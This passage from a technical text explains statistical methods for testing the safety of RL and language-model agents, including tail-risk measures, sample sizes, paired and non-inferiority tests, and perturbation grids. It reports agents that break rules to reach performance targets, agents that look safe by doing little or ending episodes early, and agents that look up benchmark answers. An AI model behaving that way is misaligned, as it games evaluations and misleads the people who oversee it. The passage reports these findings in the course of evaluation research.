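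In their Atari data, the Rainbow algorithm had a significantly higher median score than IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability metrics. Each game had only five runs, so a CVaR across runs for any fraction up to 20% was computed from a single run.

Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, used these metrics on agents that defend simulated computer networks. They trained 25 agents with each reward function and tested each agent in 1,000 episodes. In the MiniCAGE simulator, a simple reward for keeping the attacker contained gave the lowest average number of compromised machines, 1.29, compared with 1.41 for the simulator's standard reward. But in the worst 5% of results, the simple reward averaged 3.11 compromised machines and the standard reward 2.02. A developer who cares most about the worst results would therefore choose the standard reward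 in MiniCAGE. In the other simulator, simple rewards did better on both measures. Bates and colleagues recommend reporting tail risk and the spread across runs, because average reward captures neither.

### Average cost or the probability of a violation

The robot tasks described so far limit average cost. A developer can instead limit the probability that an episode's cost exceeds the same value b:

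- average-cost limit: E[C] ≤ b
- probability limit: P(C > b) ≤ ε

An average-cost limit restricts bad episodes only loosely. If costs are never negative, an average of at most 25 guarantees that no more than one episode in ten costs 250 or more. In the earlier example, eight of 128 episodes cost 300 each and the rest cost nothing. The average is within that limit, but the CVaR of the worst 10% is 187.5. A probability limit restricts how often violations occur but allows them to be arbitrarily severe. Requiring the CVaR of the worst fraction ε to stay within b is stricter than either limit.

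In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) extended a training method from average-cost limits to probability limits, such as a maximum chance of collision during an episode. They point out that, with a suitable cost, an average-cost limit can imply a probability limit, but the two are not equivalent. For example, suppose each unsafe step costs 1. If the average total cost per episode is at most 0.01, at most 1% of episodes can contain an unsafe step. But an agent that takes 50 unsafe steps in 0.1% of its episodes, and none in the rest, has an average cost of 0.05. It breaks the average limit even though it meets a 1% limit on the probability of an unsafe episode.

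A guarantee that holds "with high probability" may limit only average cost. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the probability refers to the randomness of learning, and the guarantee covers average cost, so individual episodes can still exceed the limit. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a check on each action, because a policy can stay within its average budget and still take isolated unsafe actions.

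Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured the gap for five standard algorithms on navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. They ran each agent for 100 episodes and calculated the CVaR of the worst 10%. On a task similar to the hazard-zone example, CPO had an average cost of 19 and a CVaR of 139. Across all algorithms and tasks, the CVaR was 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. Tetteh and Fleming averaged the CVaR over the one to four training runs behind each result, which could still hide a particularly bad agent, but the excesses are too large for the small samples to explain.

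Under stricter limits on tasks with many hazards, the methods penalized cost more heavily and the agents almost stopped reaching goals, but their worst episodes stayed far above the limit. On some tasks that limit a walking or running robot's speed, several methods did control the worst episodes without losing much reward. Whether a given kind of method can meet a limit on the tail may therefore depend on the task.

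In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) trained agents under a probability limit that allowed at most 2% of episodes to exceed the cost limit. They ran 30 seeds per method and reported both the average violation rate and the share of runs that met the 2% limit. The table includes a version of CPO that limits the probability directly, two methods that limit CVaR (CPPO and CVaR-CPO), and the paper's own method, Canary.

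| Task | Method | Average violation rate | Runs within the 2% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt (a walking robot with limited energy) | CPO | 3.0% | 0% |
| PointGoal | CPPO | 4.5% | 47% |
| PointGoal | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% |
| IcyLake (a grid with icy tiles) | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% |
| IcyLake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% |

On IcyLake, CVaR-CPO met the limit on average, but nearly half of its runs did not. CPPO had a higher average violation rate on PointGoal than CPO had on EcoAnt, yet almost half of CPPO's runs complied and none of CPO's did. The average is therefore a poor guide to how many runs are safe. Even when 26 of 30 runs (87%) comply, the exact 95% upper bound on the share of unsafe runs is 28%. These rates are averages over the second half of training, so they do not establish that the finished agents are safe.

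Probability limits are also harder to check. To estimate a violation rate of 2% with a standard error of a tenth of its value, a tester needs about 4,900 independent episodes, and a stricter limit requires more. Tangri and Calliess avoid relying on rare violations by using Cantelli's inequality, which needs only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the cost:

P(C ≥ b) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (b − μ)²), for μ < b

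This inequality holds for any distribution with a finite variance, but it is very conservative. Guaranteeing a 2% limit requires an average cost seven standard deviations below b. In the example with eight bad episodes out of 128, the inequality gives an upper limit of 99%, although the observed rate is 6.25%. Being this conservative also lowers performance. On IcyLake, Canary earned an average reward of 0.67, compared with 0.93 for CVaR-CPO.

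### Reporting performance and safety separately

The IQM is still useful for measuring task performance, despite its weaknesses as a safety measure. A researcher who compares task scores from a few runs is right to want a summary that one unlucky run cannot distort. If one training run in ten fails to learn the task, the developer can usually see this and train again with some extra computing time, but an unsafe agent may look fine until it causes harm.

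Agarwal and colleagues suggested supplementing the IQM with the average of the lowest-scoring 25% of runs, a CVaR, to track progress on the hardest tasks. The *Deep Reinforcement Learning* textbook similarly recommends robust averages for performance, plus worst-case and tail measures for safety-critical tasks.

Merging performance and safety into one score would bring back the problem of choosing a penalty, since enough reward could make up for any amount of harm. Safety figures alone are not enough, as the agents that drove very little showed. In Tetteh and Fleming's navigation test, CPO had the lowest average cost of the five algorithms, but its task score was 2.9, compared with about 25 for three of the others. Performance and safety results should therefore come from the same agents and episodes.

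Reporting several measures gives a developer more chances to emphasize the most flattering one, so the developer should name the main safety measure and its limit before testing. A report on only ten runs also has room to print every agent's failure rate beside its task score.

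## How many runs it takes to show that one agent is safer than another

Suppose a developer changes the training method for the hazard-zone robot, trains five new agents and finds that they fail less often on average than five old ones. Another ten runs might reverse that result. *Power* is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when the difference is real. A power calculation, done before the experiment, shows how many runs are needed to reach a chosen power.

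### From the spread between runs to a number of runs

Suppose each of two methods has n training runs, and results vary between runs of the same method with standard deviation σ. Each method's average then has variance σ²/n. The variances of independent averages add, so the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). In a two-sided test at the 5% level, the observed difference is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

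If the true difference is δ, the observed difference varies around δ and falls more than 0.84 standard errors short of it in 20% of experiments. For the test to succeed in the other 80%, δ has to lie 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold:

δ = (1.96 + 0.84) σ√(2/n), and therefore n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7 σ²/δ²

For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84 and the factor rises from 15.7 to 21. Halving δ quadruples the number of runs.

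Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applies the formula to language models whose scores had a σ of about 5 points. Detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs of each method, and detecting a 2-point gain takes about 100. The σ has to come from complete training runs with different seeds. Verma points out that neither the variation between checkpoints (copies of one network saved during training) nor the error from testing on a limited number of questions can replace it.

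Tetteh and Fleming's driving agents on the easy setting had an average catastrophe rate of 28%, with a standard deviation (σ) of 11.9 points between agents. Showing that a new method lowers the average by 10 points would take 23 runs of each method, with 50 episodes per run. Testing each agent in 1,000 episodes would reduce σ to about 10 points and the number of runs per method to 17. The table gives the number of runs per method for three values of σ.

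| True difference | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 5 points | σ = 11.9 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1 | 4 | 23 |
| 5 points | 2 | 16 | 89 |
| 2 points | 9 | 99 | 556 |
| 1 point | 36 | 393 | 2,223 |

The smallest entries are too low because the formula treats σ as known. A tester who estimates σ from the same runs needs a t-test, which has a higher threshold than 1.96. This raises the entry of 4 to 6 and the entry of 16 to 17. One run of each method gives no estimate of σ.

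Lowering σ can take fewer resources than adding runs. In one of Verma's comparisons, runs with four-bit model weights had about a third of the spread of runs with sixteen-bit weights, which cut the required number of runs from 56 to about 7. This helps only if the developer will also train the released agent with four-bit weights.

### Planning from a small pilot

In 2018, Colas and colleagues calculated the statistical power of a comparison between two versions of DDPG, an algorithm for controlling simulated robots. The first version explored by adding noise to its actions and the second by adding noise to its network's weights. With five seeds each on HalfCheetah, their average scores were 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. Welch's t-test, which allows the two methods to have different spreads, gave p = 0.1. If the true difference was as large as the observed one,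 a one-sided test with five seeds had a 51% chance of missing it. With ten seeds the chance was 19%, and an experiment with ten seeds per version detected a difference (p = 0.0037).

That example takes δ from the pilot runs, which is risky because a pilot that looks promising tends to overstate the difference. A safety tester should set δ to the smallest improvement that would matter.

The pilot's estimate of σ is uncertain too. Colas and colleagues calculated that detecting a difference of 0.9σ takes 17 seeds per method. A five-seed pilot can easily underestimate σ by 40%, and the tester would then plan only seven seeds per method and have slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting the difference. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 pilot runs, followed by more runs than the formula gives.

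Small samples also produce false positives. When the team compared five runs of DDPG with five more runs of the same code, Welch's test gave p = 0.031. The bootstrap had about twice its nominal error rate with five runs per group, so the team prefers Welch's test and advises against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs.

### A hundred runs of each Atari algorithm

Agarwal and colleagues measured how small samples had affected research on the Atari 100k benchmark, in which an algorithm has the equivalent of two to three hours of play to learn each of 26 games. Most papers had used three or five runs. The team trained five published algorithms 100 times each on every game, then repeatedly drew smaller sets from those runs to see how much the results of an ordinary study would vary. The experiments took 2,400 to 3,600 days of processor time.

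Some published rankings changed on closer examination. An algorithm called OTR had a higher reported median score than another, DER, but a larger sample of runs suggested that DER was better. CURL also appeared to beat DER, because its developers had reported the highest of ten evaluations during training. When DER was scored the same way, it did far better than CURL. Detecting a true 25% improvement in scores took 25 runs using the median, and detecting a 10% improvement took 100. Using the interquartile mean required far fewer runs.

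Few teams can do 100 runs, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend the *stratified bootstrap*. For each game separately, it draws N runs at random from the N available, allowing repeats. It then calculates the summary score from all the drawn runs, and repeats both steps thousands of times. The middle 95% of the resulting scores form the confidence interval. Because the summary uses N scores from each of 26 games, the method works with fewer runs than a bootstrap on one game.

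In a check against 200 runs of DER, the intervals contained the true summary score about 95% of the time with ten runs per game, but less often with three. Three runs allow only ten different resamples of a game, and none can include a result worse than the worst of the three. For the average score on a single game, coverage was often too low even with 30 runs. A safety claim about one task therefore can't rely on the precision gained by pooling many tasks.

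Ten runs may be too few even with pooling. In *Position*, a paper on the limits of benchmarks, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) ran eight algorithms on 14 small classic tasks, about 334,000 times for each combination of algorithm and task, and treated the results as the truth. They simulated 1,000 studies of each size, from 10 to 1,000 runs per combination. With every task weighted equally, bootstrap intervals were unreliable below about 100 runs per combination. Identifying the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands.

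The two studies use different tasks and scores, and they also apply different standards. Jordan and colleagues required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be correct at once, so they had to use the extreme ends of the bootstrap distribution, which a small sample represents badly. They advise softening claims about rankings and adding controlled experiments on how an algorithm works, since some of those are feasible with very few runs.

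### Repeated tests of coding agents

For a finished language model, a run is often one complete pass through a benchmark. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, published in February 2026, measured how much results vary between passes. It tested three models on the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified, using two scaffolds (the programs that connect a model to its tools) and two sampling settings. Each of the 12 combinations was run for ten passes, giving 60,000 attempts in total.

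Among ten runs with identical settings, the highest and lowest success rates were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. The standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At the median standard deviation, showing a 2-point improvement on these 500 tasks takes nine runs per agent, and showing a 1-point improvement takes 36. A 2-point gain from running each agent once is therefore weak evidence of improvement.

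Making the model always choose its most likely next word did not remove the variation. In one pair of passes at that setting, the model's reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens (pieces of words) and then differed by a phrase. One pass then searched a single file and failed the task, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded.

### Halving a rare failure rate

For two finished agents tested in independent episodes, the failure rates themselves determine the variance. An episode that fails with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so the formula becomes

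n = (z₁ + z₂)² [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test or 1.645 for a one-sided one, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. To detect a halving from 1% to 0.5%, it gives the same numbers that Kaur reports: 3,679 prompts per model for a one-sided test and 4,670 for a two-sided one. Yet 299 clean prompts are enough to bound one model's rate at 1%.

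Much of this gap comes from power, because a model with a 0.5% failure rate passes the 299-prompt test only 22% of the time. Giving that model an 80% chance of passing takes about 1,900 prompts, with up to 12 failures allowed. Comparing two models takes nearly twice as many prompts per model, or 7,358 in total, because the second model's failure rate is also uncertain.

When the failure rate p is low, a clean test takes about 3/p prompts, while detecting a halving of that rate takes about 37/p prompts per model. At a rate of 0.1%, that is 37,000 prompts for each model. Most public test suites are far smaller. Kaur calculated that AdvBench, with 520 prompts, has a 22.6% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%, and that the largest of eight suites, with 2,100 items, has a 59.3% chance. At a starting rate of 8%, half of the eight suites had adequate power to detect a halving.

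Large differences are much easier to detect. Roughly 100 episodes of each agent can distinguish a failure rate of 10% from one of 1%, but they cannot show that the better agent meets a 1% limit. A comparison alone never establishes how safe the better agent is. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* that a record of which of two options was ahead after each trial looks statistically the same whether their success rates are 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%.

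Xu and colleagues also tested how language-model agents recover from failed tasks. For one model, separate tests agreed on the best recovery action 85.4% of the time, but only because every action had failed, so all of them tied. The chosen action succeeded in only 1.4% of attempts. Small gaps between actions were also hard to confirm. With a conservative method that assumes little about the data, 128 attempts per action were enough to certify the best action 97.9% of the time when the gap was 40 points. When the gap was 6 points, the method certified the best action less than 0.1% of the time, even with 512 attempts per action.

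### Testing both agents under the same conditions

A *paired* design exposes both agents or methods to the same source of chance and analyzes the differences within pairs. If r is the correlation between paired results and both methods have standard deviation σ, the average difference over n pairs has variance

2σ²(1 − r)/n

so the number of runs shrinks by a factor of 1 − r. A correlation of 0.9 cuts it to a tenth.

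*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) gives an example from a simulated economy in which a government learns its tax policy, with or without the option of paying a basic income. The two versions shared 22 seeds, and their results had correlations between 0.68 and 0.99. In one experiment, the basic income lowered wealth inequality by 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the paired 95% interval ran from a reduction of 0.052 to a reduction of 0.027. Treating the runs as independent widened the interval to between a reduction of 0.097 and an increase of 0.018, which leaves even the direction of the effect uncertain.

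Sharing a seed does not guarantee such a correlation. When Agarwal and colleagues trained DER twice with each of 100 seeds, the two sets of results were only weakly correlated, even though they differed only through hardware effects. A tester should therefore measure r before relying on it. If r is zero, pairing does not improve precision and makes a difference slightly harder to detect, because the t-test threshold is 2.78 for five pairs but 2.31 for two independent groups of five. If r is negative, pairing makes the comparison less precise.

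Two finished agents can instead be tested on the same prompts or hazard layouts. Only the prompts on which their outcomes differ then help show which agent is safer. If the agents are equally safe, each of those prompts is equally likely to favor either one, so *McNemar's test* checks whether the split is more uneven than fair coin flips would plausibly produce. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, tests two generations of the Qwen model on 812 matched combinations of task and agent software. Over four runs of each, attacks compromised only the older model in 310 combinations and only the newer one in five. Chance cannot plausibly explain such an uneven split, even if the combinations are not fully independent because some tasks are related.

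Pairing reduces the number of runs needed more when the agents tend to fail on the same prompts. Suppose an update halves a 1% failure rate by fixing half of the old failures and adding no new ones. A one-sided paired test then needs about 1,300 shared prompts for 80% power, while an unpaired test needs 3,679 for each model. If the two versions' failures are unrelated, pairing reduces the number of runs by almost nothing.

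### Many comparisons and the best of several runs

A developer may compare two agents on 20 kinds of unsafe behavior. If the agents are equally safe on all of them and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one comparison is significant at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction, which Colas and colleagues recommend, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20, each comparison needs p below 0.0025, and the factor in the sample-size formula rises from 15.7 to about 30. The same problem arises when a test has many perturbation settings.

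The correction reduces false claims of improvement but also makes real deterioration harder to detect. A developer checking whether an update has made any of the 20 behaviors worse should keep the looser threshold and retest any behavior that crosses it on new episodes.

Reporting only the best of several runs also favors the method with more runs. If scores are normally distributed, the best of ten runs is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of three is 0.85 above it. With a standard deviation of 5 points, a method with ten runs will appear about 3.5 points better than an identical method with three. Users could train several agents and keep the best, but Agarwal and colleagues point out that this would be a different algorithm from training one.

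Reporting only the best of several settings also inflates an agent's score. The published results for an algorithm called SUNRISE used the best of eight configurations for each game. Agarwal and colleagues applied the same selection to another algorithm, DER, varying a setting that had no effect, and reproduced much of SUNRISE's apparent advantage.

Small tests of checkpoints can mislead a developer too. Verma describes a checkpoint that scored 66.7% on a set of about 36 trivia questions but only 55.6% on a set of 500. In safety tests, the danger is that a checkpoint will look flawless by chance. If ten checkpoints each fail in 5% of episodes and the developer runs 50 separate episodes of each, there is a 55% chance that at least one shows no failures.

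### Whether to use significance tests at all

Agarwal and colleagues advise against significance tests and prefer reporting the size of the effect with a confidence interval. A test sorts results into significant and not significant, which readers tend to take as "real" and "not real". But significance also depends on the amount of data, so a trivial difference can pass the test with enough data and an important one can fail it with too little. In their own data, the improvement of the algorithm SPR over DER was not significant with 5 to 15 runs, but more runs showed that it was real.

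Henderson's and Colas's teams had both recommended tests, but using intervals instead makes little practical difference. A 95% interval for a difference excludes zero exactly when the matching test is significant at the 5% level, and the interval also shows how large the difference could be. Readers have to look at the interval for the difference itself, not at whether the two methods' separate intervals overlap. If two methods have average costs of 20 ± 4 and 26 ± 4, their intervals overlap, but the difference is 6 ± 5.7, which excludes zero.

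Releasing an agent is still a yes-or-no decision, so the developer needs a threshold somewhere. The objection is strongest when that threshold is zero. The developer can instead decide in advance how large a difference would matter and compare the whole interval with that value.

### Showing that an update is no less safe

Often the developer only wants to show that a new version is no worse than the old one. This can't be assumed, because newer models are not reliably safer. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, used 40 scenarios in which an agent can reach a performance target by breaking a rule. The observed rate of misconduct fell from one generation to the next in five of the nine model families and rose in the other four.

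A result of "no significant difference" does not show that two agents are equally safe, because a test with few episodes will usually produce it either way. In the same benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B each misbehaved in 43.8% of 80 runs. If those runs were independent, the 95% interval for the difference between the two rates would still extend 15 percentage points on either side of zero.

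Before a *non-inferiority test*, the developer names a margin M, the largest acceptable increase in the failure rate. The test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the new version is worse by at least M. The developer may reject that assumption only if the one-sided 95% upper bound on the increase is below M.

Suppose the old version fails on five of 520 prompts and the new one on nine of another 520. The difference is not significant, but the upper bound on the increase is about 1.9 points, so the update fails a non-inferiority test with a margin of 1 point. The new version's failure rate could be three times the old one's observed rate of 1%.

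If both versions truly fail at rate p, the number of episodes of each for 80% power is

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² · 2p(1 − p)/M²

At a failure rate of 1%, a test with a margin of 1 percentage point needs about 1,200 episodes of each version, and a test with a margin of half a point needs about 4,900. A comparison of two training methods uses σ² in place of p(1 − p), so each method needs 12.4σ²/M² runs. If σ is 5 points and the margin is 2 points, that is 78 runs of each method.

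An easy test makes non-inferiority simple to show, because two agents that never meet a difficult situation will both appear safe. The developer can guard against this by including an agent known to be less safe and checking that the test detects the difference.

Small permitted increases can also add up. If each of five updates raises the failure rate by half a percentage point, all five can satisfy a margin of just over half a point while the rate climbs from 1% to 3.5%. The developer should therefore compare every update with the same original version and also check it against an absolute limit.

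## How many perturbations to test, and how to choose them

The bounds so far describe an agent only under the conditions of its test. A hazard-zone robot that fails in under 1% of simulated episodes may do much worse when its compass is noisy or its motors respond late. A *perturbation* is a deliberate change to the test conditions, such as sensor noise, a delayed action, a reworded request or a failing tool. A developer who tests perturbations can make three different claims:

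- Average: the failure rate is at most 1% when conditions vary according to a stated distribution.
- Grid: the failure rate is at most 1% at each of a list of chosen settings.
- Worst case: the failure rate is at most 1% under every condition in a stated range.

### Drawing conditions at random

For a claim about the average, the tester draws a new condition for every episode. Suppose the robot's test varies sensor noise, action noise, delay, friction, the robot's mass and the number of hazards. Each episode has its own random combination of these and counts as one independent trial, so 299 clean episodes still support a 1% limit, no matter how many factors the test varies.

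The average failure rate can be low even if the robot always fails in some rare conditions. The developer can put an upper bound on the share of such conditions by counting each condition as one trial, as with training runs earlier. A condition counts as bad if the robot's failure rate in it exceeds 1%. If the robot completes 299 episodes without a failure in each of 62 randomly chosen conditions, or 18,538 episodes in total, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that at most 5% of conditions are bad.

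*PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) draws a similar distinction between testing one random disturbance in each sampled state and testing many. Its guarantees hold only for the distribution the samples came from. The paper describes a uniform distribution as a natural choice for an unknown system, because it gives every state equal importance. But if the sensor noise in testing is uniform between 0 and 10%, half of the test episodes have more than 5% noise. A robot whose sensors are usually better than that will have a different average failure rate in use than in testing.

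Control engineers call this use of random conditions the *scenario approach*. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, gives the guarantee in the same two parts as the earlier bounds: a limit ε on the probability that a new condition violates the requirement, and a risk of error δ. The approach also covers a developer who adjusts a controller until it meets the requirement in all N sampled conditions. *Distributed Algorithms for Robust Convex Optimization via the Scenario Approach* (2016) gives the number of conditions needed when the developer adjusts n numbers:

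Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ, summing over i from 0 to n − 1

This is the binomial sum for a test that allows n − 1 failures, so tuning n numbers on the sampled conditions weakens the evidence as much as n − 1 failures would. A 1% limit at 95% confidence takes 299 conditions with one adjustable number and 1,693 with eleven. The formula applies only to convex problems, in which any solution that is best among its neighbors is best overall. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so a developer who trained an agent on the sampled conditions has to test it on new ones.

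### Testing every point of a grid

Random draws rarely produce extreme combinations. All six of the robot's variables lie in the top tenth of their ranges in only one in a million conditions, so a tester would need about three million draws for a 95% chance of trying one such condition. A grid of each variable's lowest and highest values covers every combination of these extremes in only 64 settings.

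But a grid with L levels of each of d variables has Lᵈ settings, and each setting needs its own test. More settings also give an unsafe agent more chances to pass one by luck, so the tester needs the Bonferroni correction again. For nine settings, the correction divides a 10% risk of error by nine. Certifying a 5% limit at 90% confidence then takes 88 clean episodes at each setting, compared with 45 if there were only one setting.

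| Variables, with three levels each | Settings | Clean episodes per setting | Total episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 88 | 792 |
| 4 | 81 | 131 | 10,611 |
| 6 | 729 | 174 | 126,846 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 260 | 15,352,740 |

The correction adds fairly few episodes, because the number needed per setting grows only with the logarithm of the number of settings. Most of the growth in the total comes from having more settings in the grid. A claim about the average across settings, at the same limit and confidence, would take 45 clean episodes however many variables the test included.

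A developer can skip the correction if it will claim only that the agent meets the limit at all nine settings, and will make no claim if any setting fails. If that claim is false, the agent exceeds the limit in at least one setting, and that setting passes its own test at most 10% of the time. The developer can then use 45 clean episodes per setting. The correction is necessary if the developer wants to report which settings passed, or an upper bound for each.

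Zero-failure tests work poorly for grids because even a good agent has many chances to fail. An agent that fails in 0.5% of episodes at every setting has only a 2% chance of completing all 792 episodes without a failure. If the test instead runs 195 episodes per setting and allows up to three failures at each, the agent's chance of passing at every setting rises to 86%, and the risk of a false pass stays below 10%.

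### Twelve control agents with noisy sensors and actions

CORE-RL, published in October 2026, applies a corrected grid to control agents. GS and colleagues designed it for a buyer who receives a finished agent as a sealed program. The buyer can send the agent observations and receive actions, but cannot inspect its network or training. The procedure has five steps:

1. Define failure. An episode fails if the agent does not complete the task, or if its total cost exceeds a limit, here 100. Counting both prevents an agent from passing by ending its episodes early.
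2. Add noise to the observations before the agent receives them, and to its actions before the simulator carries them out. Each kind of noise has three levels (0, 0.05 and 0.10, scaled to the range of each variable), which makes nine settings.
3. Run 10,000 episodes at each setting, with a fresh starting state and fresh noise every time.
4. Calculate the exact (Clopper–Pearson) upper bound on the failure rate at each setting, using a 10% risk of error divided by nine.
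5. Pass the settings whose bound is at most 5%. Together they form the agent's *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the buyer may use it.

The researchers tested four algorithms on three tasks: steering a point robot to goals among hazards, doing the same with a car, and making a four-legged "ant" run within a speed limit. They trained each algorithm from a single seed on each task, so the results describe twelve individual agents rather than the four algorithms in general.

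One car agent failed in 4.60% of episodes without any noise. This is below the 5% limit, but the agent did not pass because the upper bound on its failure rate was 5.10%. Without the correction, the bound would have been about 4.88% and the agent would have passed. With Gaussian action noise at the 0.05 level, the same agent failed in 4.44% of episodes and passed. The noise probably did not make it safer, because a difference of 0.16 percentage points is well within chance. When an agent's failure rate is this close to the limit, chance partly determines which settings it passes. If the true rate were 4.6%, the buyer would need to run about 28,000 episodes to give the agent an 80% chance of passing a single setting.

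A point robot trained with TRPO-Lagrangian passed easily without noise but failed in 68% of episodes when both kinds of Gaussian noise were at their highest level.

| Observation noise | Action noise | All failures | Goal not reached | Cost above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.9% | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| 0 | 0.10 | 3.0% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| 0.05 | 0 | 38.9% | 31.0% | 11.2% |
| 0.10 | 0 | 67.4% | 62.0% | 15.2% |
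| 0.10 | 0.10 | 68.2% | 63.1% | 15.1% |

Nearly all of the increase comes from observation noise, and in most of the added failures, the robot never reached its goal. The noise also made violations of the cost limit seven times as common. As with some of the driving agents, an agent could also appear safe because it did little. One ant trained with PPO broke the cost limit in 97.5% of episodes without noise and in none with observation noise of 0.05, but with that noise it failed its task 86% of the time.

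Testing one perturbation at a time would take far fewer episodes, since six variables at three levels each need 13 settings instead of 729. But it can miss perturbations that do harm only in combination. In a third set of CORE-RL tests, which used another form of noise with levels up to 0.06, an ant trained with TRPO-Lagrangian failed in 3.1% of episodes with the highest observation noise and 3.5% with the highest action noise, and passed at both settings. With both kinds of noise together, it failed in 6.4% of episodes and did not pass.

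The results also depend heavily on the cost limit. The TRPO-Lagrangian agents trained with an average-cost limit of 25, but the test counted a violation only when an episode's cost exceeded 100. In the third set of tests, the point robot's upper bound averaged 3.3% over the nine settings. With a limit of 25 per episode, it would have averaged 47.5%.

GS and colleagues also used Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that each value lies in a known range, to bound average reward and cost. The point robot's average reward was 21.7, but the lower bound was −278. These figures imply an assumed range of about 20,000. With a range that wide, a tester would need about 900 million episodes to bring the bound within one point of the average. Counting failures avoids this problem because each episode contributes only 0 or 1.

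The 90% confidence applies to each agent and each type of noise separately. Tests of the car agents also changed friction and mass, randomized physics, delayed actions and altered layouts, which brought the total to 75 settings per agent. Correcting for all 75 at once would raise the number of clean episodes per setting from 88 to 130.

### The worst condition in a range

A grid leaves gaps between its settings, and a random sample can miss a dangerous condition. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) points out that a system can meet its requirement in every sampled case and still violate it in an untested one. The alternative is to calculate a guarantee for every value in the range, but the book describes that problem as NP-hard, which means no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time. GS and colleagues also consider it computationally intractable to prove that a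 sealed neural network has no errors.

Without a proof, a worst-case claim needs an assumption that connects the tested conditions to the untested ones. Larger perturbations are not always worse, so a tester cannot assume that the most extreme setting covers the milder ones. In the CORE-RL layout tests, a car agent trained with PPO failed in 20% of episodes with the original layout, 91% with "mild" changes and 68% with "hard" ones. Testing only the original and hard layouts would have missed the highest failure rate of the three.

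Another candidate is smoothness, a limit on how fast the failure rate can change between neighboring conditions. The point robot's failure rate rose by 36 percentage points as observation noise went from 0 to 0.05, so the grid does not show where it crossed 5%. If the rate never changed faster than its average over that interval, the tester would need about 37 noise levels between 0 and 0.10, instead of three, to ensure that the rate at every untested level was within one percentage point of the rate at the nearest tested level. The rate must rise at least that fast somewhere in the interval, so even 37 levels may be too few. The developer also has to justify the assumed limit, since a few tested points cannot establish it.

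The remaining option is to search for the worst condition, using the result of each episode to choose the next condition. Finding a failure disproves a worst-case claim, but finding none may only mean that the search was weak. CORE-RL calls its third form of noise adversarial. The TRPO-Lagrangian point robot failed in 2.9% of episodes with adversarial observation noise of 0.06, but in 25.2% with uniform random noise of 0.05. The worst perturbation in a range cannot be milder than a random one from the same range, so either the two kinds of noise had different scales or the adversarial noise was far from the worst case. Passing that test therefore does not support a worst-case claim.

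### Reworded requests and failing tools

Many perturbations of a language-model agent have no natural scale. For example, the ways to phrase a request do not lie between a minimum and a maximum. A Princeton University study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic under several kinds of change. It used the 165 GAIA questions described earlier and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent handles bookings and refunds for a simulated customer. It excluded another 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them.

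Each agent attempted every task five times under ordinary conditions. GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations but the same meaning. In another test, software injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into 20% of tool calls. A fourth test changed the format of data and tool interfaces, for instance by renaming fields or reformatting dates. The robustness score for each change is the agent's accuracy with the change divided by its ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. An agent that solves 80% of the original tasks and 72% of the reworded tasks scores 0.90.

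The final version of the study added newer models and blocked several ways for agents to look up the GAIA answers. The scores below are the latest from Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* and cover both benchmarks.

| Measure | Lowest of 15 agents | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same outcome across repeated runs | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Robustness to reworded requests | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
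| Robustness to changed formats | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Share of tasks without a rule violation | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The first row is the average of (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of a task's five runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs end the same way, and 0.36 if one differs. With only five runs, a task the agent solves half the time will average 0.2 instead of 0, so the scores somewhat overstate consistency.

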